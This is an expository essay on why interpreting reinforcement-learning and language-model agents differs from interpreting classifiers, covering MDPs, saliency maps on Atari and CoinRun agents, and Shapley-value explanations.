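# Why interpreting sequential decision makers differs from interpreting classifiers

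## What a classifier does, what an agent does, and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers built most of its methods for models that take one input and return one answer. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label, and the explanation has to account for that label. Many AI systems now act many times in a row, such as networks that play games, steer robots or repair software. Their actions change what they receive next, and people judge the whole run by how it ends. Researchers have largely carried the existing methods over to these systems, but they disagree about what an explanation of such a system should explain, and how well the methods work depends on the answer.

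### One input, one label

A classifier is a function y = f(x) that maps an input x to a label y. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) retrained an image network to name the source of a sound from its spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The network labels 88% of the test recordings correctly. A figure like this assumes that the inputs are independent of one another and all come from the same fixed distribution, which statisticians abbreviate to i.i.d. When the network mistakes rain for a vacuum cleaner, the mistake doesn't affect which recording comes next, so an explanation only needs to cover how the network got from that spectrogram to that label.

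### The agent and its environment

The standard description of an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP), which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. An MDP has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

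A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. The state is the cell the robot occupies, and the actions are "left" and "right". On a dry floor, "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 1. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step earns 0. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

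The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In the systems at issue here it is a neural network. Letting policy and environment take turns produces a trajectory: state, action, reward, next state and so on to the end of the run. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

p(τ | π) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

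The factors in a run's probability alternate between the world and the network, starting with the world. Someone who understood the network completely would still need the world's factors to predict a run.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from time t on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and goes straight to the charger collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which makes a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Value functions are expected returns. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards:

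V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The values below are for a robot whose policy is always to go right. A move left in cell 1 hits the wall and wastes a step.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, which equals Q for "right" | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Q for "left" | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

These values depend on the policy as well as the corridor. For example, cell 3 has a lower value if the robot dithers. A trained network has at best an estimate of these values, which may be wrong.

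The temporal difference error, or TD error, measures how expectations shift from one step to the next:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the robot's value estimates date from a dry floor and somebody has since waxed it. In cell 3 the wheels spin and the robot stays where it is. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The next two moves succeed, with TD errors of zero. The return from cell 3 turns out to be 0.81 where the estimate was 0.9, a shortfall of exactly 0.09. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* derives the general rule: if the estimates stay fixed during the run,

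Gₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

TD errors thus divide the gap between forecast and result among the moments when the forecast changed, but they don't show which decisions caused the gap. In the chapter's example, a driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip and gets home after 43 minutes. The forecast rises by ten minutes when it rains, falls by five after a clear highway, rises by five behind a slow truck and by three more at the end, though none of the driver's decisions caused these changes.

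### What the agent cannot see, and what it brings on itself

Now change the corridor. The charger stands at one end or the other, at random, and the robot starts in cell 3, where a lamp shows which end it is. The camera takes in only the current cell, and cells 2 and 4 are both bare grey wall. The true state includes the charger's side, but the observation in cell 4 does not. Researchers call this a partially observable MDP. To do better than guess, the robot needs a memory state, some vector m that the network updates at every step from the previous memory, the last action and the new observation:

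mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The robot's move in cell 4 depends on the input it received one step earlier. The move can't be explained from its current input, which shows only grey wall.

A second complication is that a policy's actions affect which inputs it receives later. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to copy an expert's action in each state the expert visited. If the copy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the copy has T chances to make a first mistake, which may lead it into states that no demonstration covered, where it may err at every remaining step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing. A classifier with the same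 error rate would make one mistake on average over 100 independent inputs.

This is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach it. The extra cost depends largely on whether mistakes are reversible. If the error rate is ε on the copy's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add when the expert takes over afterwards. For a robot, u is small in a corridor where it can turn round, but large next to an open stairwell. Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the copy act, has the expert label the states it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged data. Interpretability research faces the same problem, because a researcher who checks an explanation on recordings of an expert has tested it only on the expert's states, and the agent may spend its time in others.

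### Language models as agents

A language model that answers one prompt is close to a classifier. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that people rate highly, as a single-step MDP, with the prompt as the only state and the whole response as the only action. A language model agent takes many steps and observes only part of its environment. It outputs text for people to read and also actions, such as search queries or game moves, that fetch new information or change something outside the model.

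*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes the loop for TextWorld, a family of text adventure games. The context, meaning all the text the model receives, begins with the task and a description of the surroundings. The model writes a command such as "go south". The game executes it and returns a new description. The surrounding program adds the command and the new description to the context, and the model runs again. In the corridor, the context might begin with "You are in cell 3. The lamp is green", and the model might write "move right".

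Formally, the policy is π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula, with rewards included in the history. Since the model's weights stay fixed during a run, the context is what changes from step to step, and it serves as the state the policy acts on. It is also the agent's memory, where the line about the lamp remains in plain words. The state of the world, such as the contents of a server or of rooms not yet visited, stays hidden. Not every agent keeps its whole history. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a prompt that holds only the most recent observations and actions, and notes that such a window generally fails to capture the hidden state. With such a prompt, an agent in a long enough corridor would lose the line about the lamp.

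The model also makes choices within each command, which it writes one token at a time. Tokens are the word pieces that language models read and write, and the model picks each one based on the context and the tokens just before it. Wang and Ammanabrolu attach the reward for a command to its last token, because the environment does nothing until the command is complete. When picking a single token, a language model is a classifier whose labels are its vocabulary, so tools made for classifiers work on it without modification. But each explanation covers only one token in a run that may contain many thousands.

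### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and any error is fatal, then the chance of getting through t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they succeed about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the run length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

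H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points barely changes a classifier's test score, but it lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps with the same odds of success.

Real agents break the assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn almost always right. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the worse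 the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long contexts better but were no better at handling their own mistakes. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering.

Recovery has the opposite effect. When Wang and Ammanabrolu raised the allowance on programming tasks from 10 tool calls to 40, with a longer context to match, their trained model's success rate rose from 3% to 22%, because more steps gave it more chances to find and repair bugs. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted survival curves to agents' success on tasks of different lengths. For every model in the data, the risk of failing at the next moment fell as the task went on. This need not conflict with the running-total result, because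 the running total repeats one step that allows no repair, while longer real tasks mix easy and hard stretches. A run that has survived the hard stretch may face little further risk. The 37% is best used as a reference point for what independence would imply.

### Five differences

The corridor example shows how explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier. Credit has to be assigned over time, because if the robot arrives late or never arrives, an earlier step may be responsible, and the final reward does not identify that step. Memory also matters, since an action may be caused by an observation that is no longer in the input. An agent may also hold value estimates, which are internal forecasts of return that an image classifier does not need. It may plan, by forming possible sequences of moves and choosing between them by their predicted results, or it may have a habit that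 looks the same from outside. The environment also affects behaviour, so a robot that hugs the left wall may have a preference for walls or may be on a sloping floor.

### The tools

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that one can treat a policy as a classifier, with the state as input and the action as label. Much work has done this. A different survey with the same main title, by Saulières (2025), covers over 250 papers and includes agents explained with LIME and SHAP, two methods that came out of work on classifiers. The newer tools work on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In a language model, these are largely in the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its result (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

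**Attribution** scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The scores form a saliency map when drawn over an image. Researchers developed attribution to explain why a particular input received its label. For the robot, it would show whether the lamp's pixels affected the current move.

**Probes** are small models that read a chosen quantity from activations, to find out what information a layer contains. A common form is logistic regression, P = σ(w·h + b), where h is the layer's activity, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that high accuracy does not mean the network uses the information. A probe might recover the charger's side from activity that doesn't affect the wheels.

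**The logit lens** passes the activity at an intermediate layer directly through the network's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. Researchers developed it to show how a language model's prediction forms from layer to layer. In an agent, it would show which action ranks highest at an intermediate layer.

**Sparse autoencoders** address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder expands the activity x into a longer list of features h and rebuilds x from them as x̂. It is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second encourages using few features at a time. Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders need no labels (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026). However, Cirillo and colleagues warn that they are not guaranteed to learn a feature for the concept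 the researcher cares about.

**Ablation** tests whether a behaviour depends on a component by setting the component's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and recording what changes in the output.

**Activation patching** replaces a component's activity with its activity from a run on a different input, to find where a network carries the information behind an output. Cirillo and colleagues ran their sound classifier on a recording of rain and replaced the activity in one early module with that from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the label flipped. Patching any one of the first three such modules was enough to flip it. For language models, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual routine of taking two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, patching each layer in turn, and checking which layers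 restore the original output.

**Steering** adds a direction to the activations while the network runs. Researchers often find the direction by subtracting average activity under one condition from average activity under another, for example subtracting the average for negative text from the average for positive text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as a direct test of whether a feature influences the output or merely accompanies it. The test can fail even where probes succeed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that language models had near-perfect internal representations, but such interventions could not correct their errors.

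In their standard form, all seven tools examine a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output. A classifier finishes its task in one pass, but an agent makes hundreds, and researchers hold four views on what an explanation of its behaviour should cover. Some explain each decision separately, looking for the reasons in the input and the network's activity at that moment. Others hold that an action makes sense only through its consequences, so an explanation must show what the agent stood to gain or lose. A third, more ecological view is that behaviour is the joint product of agent and environment, so studying the network alone cannot account for it. A fourth group looks for a plan inside the network and explains each action as a step in carrying it out.

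## The view that each decision can be explained on its own

At any one step, an agent's network works like a classifier. With fixed weights, it takes an input and outputs a score for each available action, just as an image classifier outputs a score for each label. This also holds for agents with memory, since the memory vector can be treated as part of the input. Methods that explain a classifier's label should therefore also explain an agent's action at a given step.

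The argument extends to whole runs. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, the network contributes only the factors π(aₜ | sₜ), each of which comes from one forward pass. Explaining every pass would therefore explain everything the network contributed to the run. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering networks, Neel Nanda (2022) briefly argues that agents trained by reward are neural networks, so the same kind of techniques should work on them. Nanda, whose field is language models, called these "fairly uninformed takes" and expected agents to be harder.

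The view also suits anyone who has to answer for a particular action, such as a company that wants to know why its software agent issued a refund. In Saulières's taxonomy, an explanation can target a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. One of the survey's two examples for a single action is a method for drawing saliency maps over Atari games.

### Blurring the screen

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) examines which parts of the screen mattered to an agent's move. Earlier researchers had used gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. The resulting maps were hard to read, partly because following a gradient tends to lead to images the game would never show. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the outputs changed.

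They take the current frame I and a blurred copy of it, A. For each chosen position they blend the two with a mask M, which is strongest at that position and fades out around it:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the ball smears and its position becomes uncertain. The network then runs on both versions of the frame. These agents have two outputs, a policy and a value estimate, so each position gets two scores:

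S(policy) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

S(value) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The list z holds the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the corridor robot has raw scores of 1 for "left" and 3 for "right", and blurring the lamp changes both to 2. The lamp's policy score is then ½(1² + 1²) = 1. A patch of wall gets 0 if blurring it changes neither raw score. Repeating this for every fifth pixel gives one map for the policy, which the researchers drew in blue, and another for the value estimate, which they drew in red.

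After seeing the saliency maps, the researchers changed their minds about agents they had already watched. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. They had assumed that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But on the maps, the agent's own paddle was salient while it set up the shot, and the ball was barely salient. They inferred that the agent had learned an exact series of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable. In SpaceInvaders, an alien became salient first for the policy and later for the value estimate, which they interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the far left of the wall became salient for the value estimate and stayed so for about 70 frames while the agent dug a tunnel there.

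Greydanus and colleagues also tested their saliency method on agents with a planted flaw. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. Both groups reached human scores and looked similar when playing, but their saliency maps differed clearly, with the hints salient for the first group. Of 31 students who compared videos of the two kinds of Breakout agent, 35.5% judged the agent trained with random hints to be more robust, and 58.1% did when saliency maps were added. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that saliency gives real insight into an agent's decisions, but thought that satisfying explanations would need many techniques.

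### Editing the CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose a game with more variety. In CoinRun, the agent dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate amounts to a discounted chance of finishing. The network sees one small image at a time and has no memory, which makes it about as close to a classifier as an agent can be.

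They attributed the value estimate to a hidden layer instead of to pixels. Let a be that layer's activity and F the rest of the network. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the activity from zero to a in small steps and adds up what each unit contributes on the way:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The contributions sum to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and a baseline. The researchers then grouped the units into a few features, many of which matched kinds of object, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left.

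The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features usually made the reason clear. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it lost track of the hidden saw, and the agent drifted into it. The network also had brief "hallucinations", such as when the agent's own crouching figure activated the saw feature and the value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The researchers found such moments by searching for actions that turned out much better or worse than the value estimates predicted. They therefore needed a measure based on later steps to choose which single step to explain.

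To check the features, they edited the network. If v is a feature's direction in the layer's activity, multiplying the next layer's weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² makes that layer ignore v (I is here the identity matrix). They did this for saws and for left-moving enemies, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. These are the shares of levels failed, by cause:

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
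|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits did what the attributions predicted and little else. Enemies can change direction, which may account for the 0.97%. But the edits were incomplete. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original agent ran into them in 32.2% of levels. The edit produced well under half of that effect, so the network must have some other way of detecting saws.

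Hilton and colleagues suspected that the agent's features were interpretable because it had trained on random levels. Under their diversity hypothesis, interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, the training environment varies enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and they found readable features for objects but not for simple visual patterns or the game's overall dynamics. They retrained the agent on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers rated the resulting features. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable with 100 levels and about 84% with 100,000, while success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The raters could partly guess which network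 they were rating. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Moving the bricks

Atari games offer much less variety. Breakout, for example, starts with the same wall every time. A year before the CoinRun work, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers interpreted saliency maps of such games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Eight claims, including the accounts of Pong and SpaceInvaders, came from Greydanus and colleagues, who tested none of them. Some claims in the literature could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

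To remedy this, they put each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, and this representation results in a certain behaviour. They then changed the game's state in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games whose internal state researchers can set, and had the game render the new screen. Blurring a patch instead produces a picture that the game could never render, and the network's response to such pictures may mean little. They used a memoryless agent for each of two games. For every altered state, they drew gradient maps, Greydanus-style blur maps, and object maps, which they made by painting out a whole object and recording the change in the Q values.

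The best-known claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the area around a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever the tunnel is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick pattern sideways, and in a further test also shifted the ball and paddle. Saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen instead of following the tunnel as it moved.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, so the score did influence it. But the score's saliency changed over time almost as it did in normal play, so the saliency map did not show how much the agent relied on the score or how it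 used it.

The last claim was that enemies become salient as they approach because the agent has learned to spot nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the link between distance and saliency was weak at best. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. Their evidence covers two games and one kind of agent. It counts against inferring a general concept and a strategy from a frame, but not against using a map to describe that frame. For example, if an agent responded to a gap in the bricks only on one side of the screen, a map of a frame with a gap there would be right about that frame, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

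### How the environment protects a wrong story

Inferring the reason for a decision from a saliency map is risky because features of an environment are often correlated. Suppose a robot's charger is always on the right and the lamp in cell 3 is always green. A saliency map might highlight the lamp, but the network could be responding to the lamp's colour, or using the lamp to recognise cell 3 and always going right from there. Both explanations fit every frame the robot will ever see, so telling them apart would require showing it a red lamp in cell 3.

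The games in these studies contain many such accidental correlations. Amidar is deterministic and its score rises as the agent covers the board, so the agent can use the score to track its progress through a memorised route. A Breakout agent encounters tunnels mostly where its own policy digs them, so tunnels are correlated with one part of the screen. Classifier data sets have accidental correlations too, but a researcher can collect examples that break them. An agent produces its own data, so its policy affects which combinations of features occur.

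Even CoinRun has a tie of this sort, because both the coin and a long wall appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues give a toy case in which the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be nearly identical, but in the second case the attribution would show the wall lowering the estimate. Nanda's list also mentions an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random positions. Their agents still played competently but went to where the coin used to be.

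An agent's memory can also make a wrong explanation hard to detect. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, but their Pong agent had a memory that could carry the ball's path over from earlier frames. One would expect low saliency for the ball if the agent was playing by rote, but also if it was following the ball closely and did not need that frame.

### Problems with the maps themselves

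Some of these problems also affect image classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews evidence that looking at a map of supposedly important pixels is not enough to judge it, and that the results of numerical tests depend on how the tester removes those pixels.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran tests of this kind on five methods and four games. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A faithful map should change a lot. Randomising the output layer changed the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues little, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up changes in the scores of all actions. For example, if blurring a patch moves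 the robot's raw scores from 1 and 3 to 3 and 5, the patch gets ½(2² + 2²) = 4, four times the lamp's score, even though the probabilities of going left and right stay the same. Counting only the action the agent chose made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

They also found that no method worked well for everything. Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers patches of the screen with a solid colour, did best at showing what raised a state's value. Another method, SARFA, did best at showing what favoured the chosen action over the others. For example, the displayed score can be good evidence of how a game is going without being a reason to choose one action over another. The other methods regularly marked it as relevant, but SARFA never did in the maps they looked at.

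### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of the single-decision view can accept most of this. They reply that researchers can use a saliency map to form a hypothesis and then test it with an intervention, as they did for the saw feature by editing the CoinRun network. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made this a routine procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They total the saliency of each object over a fixed set of frames, track the totals through training, compare several mapping methods, and then test the agent's behaviour.

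In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q values, ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which train a policy directly. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the wall above or the score display affected neither group. This is good evidence that the saliency maps reflected a real dependence on the bricks, which ordinary scores would not have revealed. It doesn't show what the agents used the bricks for, and someone had to decide in advance which objects to count.

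Even after a successful intervention, researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for a feature they had planted themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can be computed through it, with memory and screen identical to a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers can now test attribution methods on a complex machine whose workings they know completely. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only for the path from joystick to screen, and only on the console itself, not on a trained network playing its games.

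### From pixels to transcripts

In 2026 researchers have been applying the same idea to language model agents, where the input to a decision is the history so far. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal that history to the model one component at a time and record how likely the final action has become. A component's score is the gain it brings:

gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

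The researchers delete single sentences from the highest-scoring components and also test each sentence alone. In one of their cases, a financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest score went to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The cases are plausible, but there are only eight and the researchers constructed them. The score also depends on order, so if two messages carry the same information, the earlier one gets the credit. Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over orders.

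Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object that one action can have several correct explanations. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the company's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why, but the booking number comes from the customer's first request. Their benchmark therefore pairs actions with 1,396 specific questions, such as which policy applied or where a value came from. Their best system identifies the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the strongest frontier model they compared it with. Its scores come from small models that took no part in the run, and Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. The attributions are useful as an audit trail despite the errors, but they are only hypotheses about why the network produced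 the action, as saliency maps are.

### What a correct account of one decision leaves out

An account of a single decision can be correct in every detail and still leave out earlier events that explain the decision. In cell 3, the robot goes right because the lamp is green, and an edit that blinds the network to the lamp confirms this. But the account does not include the charger. The network learned to go right under a green lamp because doing so led to reward a few steps later during training, and no single forward pass contains that history. In cell 4, the account would trace the move to the memory vector, whose content came from a different pass.

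The Pong shot raises a harder problem because one could explain each paddle movement by what was on the screen at the time without mentioning that the movements together set up a winning shot. Nanda notes that the first step of a multi-step strategy makes sense only if the agent will get the next few steps right, so the reason for a move can depend on moves the agent has not yet made.

The account also doesn't show how much the decision mattered. The network's raw scores and saliency maps could be the same beside the open stairwell as in the corridor, where a wrong turn wastes only two steps.

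## The view that an action is explained by what it leads to

Training by reward strengthens actions that lead to reward, so one can read "why this action?" as a question about what the agent could expect from it. On this view, an explanation has to describe what is expected to follow the action. For example, the robot goes right in cell 3 because that leads to the charger.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, object that researchers had been explaining agents with techniques used for classifiers. Those techniques show which parts of the present scene drive an action, but not what the action is meant to achieve. Intent makes little sense for a classifier, whereas an agent may make a long series of choices to reach one result. Yau and colleagues cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions.

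Consequences also show how much a decision matters. In the corridor, going right from cell 3 has a value of 0.9 and going left 0.729, so a wrong turn lowers the value by 0.171. Beside the open stairwell, a wrong turn would lower it far more. Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected results, fewer than for any other approach to explaining actions in the survey.

### Shapley values

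One line of work keeps the idea of attribution but asks how much each part of the input contributes to the return. Its tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly. Let F be the set of players and v(C) the amount that a group C achieves without the others. Player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

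where the sum runs over every group C that does not include i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining C. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore i's average contribution over all orders.

Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a vote needs a majority. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can. If the parties join one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets ⅓ of the credit. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and shares add up when games are combined.

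To explain a model, researchers treat the input features as players and the output as the proceeds, so v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. Networks need a complete input, so researchers must choose what to substitute for unknown features. The widely used SHAP software draws replacement values as if features were independent, which can create states that never occur. Researchers can instead average the output over all states that match the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it.

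### Explaining the forecast instead of the agent

Several groups had applied Shapley values to agents' value functions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that the results explain the value function as a predictor but have no meaningful relation to how the agent behaves or performs.

Their first example is a grid two squares wide and three high, with goals in both squares of the top row. The bottom row holds states 1 and 2, and the middle row holds states 3 and 4. Every move costs 1, reaching a goal earns 10, and there is no discounting. Going north is always best, with Q-values of 8, 8, 9 and 9 in states 1 to 4. The features are the column x and the row y. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability and goes north, so it spends equal time in all four states. These are the figures for state 1:

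| Features known | Forecast for going north | Return the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | (8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.5 | 8 |
| x only | (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 | 8 |
| y only | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Learning y lowers the forecast by 0.5, whether or not x is already known, so y gets a Shapley value of −0.5 and x gets 0. These values correctly add up to 8 − 8.5. But if y were hidden from the agent, it would still go north and collect 8. The −0.5 only reflects that the bottom row is further from the goal.

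Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) produces the opposite error. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for losing and 0 for drawing. Every game ends in a draw, so every position has a value of zero and all nine squares get a Shapley value of zero. Yet in the position that Beechey and colleagues show, the opponent's two noughts in a line matter to the result, because the agent loses unless it blocks them.

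One could apply Shapley values to the policy's action probabilities instead. Beechey and colleagues accept that this explains the decision, but it doesn't show whether the decision made any difference. They imagine an agent navigating a city. At one junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally short, and the agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign rightly gets much of the credit for the turn, though the journey would be just as short without it.

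### Letting the policy change

Their alternative works out how the agent would act with a feature hidden, and then what return it would get. If only the features in C are known in state s, the agent follows the average of its policy over the matching states:

π_C(a | s) = E[ π(a | s′) | s′ has the same values as s for the features in C ]

The quantity v(C) is now the expected return from s when the agent uses π_C in s and its normal policy everywhere else. In the grid, this gives both coordinates a score of zero in every state. In noughts and crosses, the opponent's two noughts get the highest scores.

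A feature's contribution can also be negative. In a second grid, the best move is north from every square except one in the bottom row, where it is east. If an agent in the other bottom square knows only its row, it is more likely to move east, which is wrong there, so knowing the row lowers its expected return.

In a longer paper, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three things one might want to explain: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. They return to the road signs, which now show a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and gives 10 miles, though either turn is equally good. At the second it points left and gives 2 miles, and turning right leads off the map. Each action costs 1 and arriving earns 10. Direction and distance receive equal credit here, so the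 table gives the score for either one:

| What is explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: forecast of the return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

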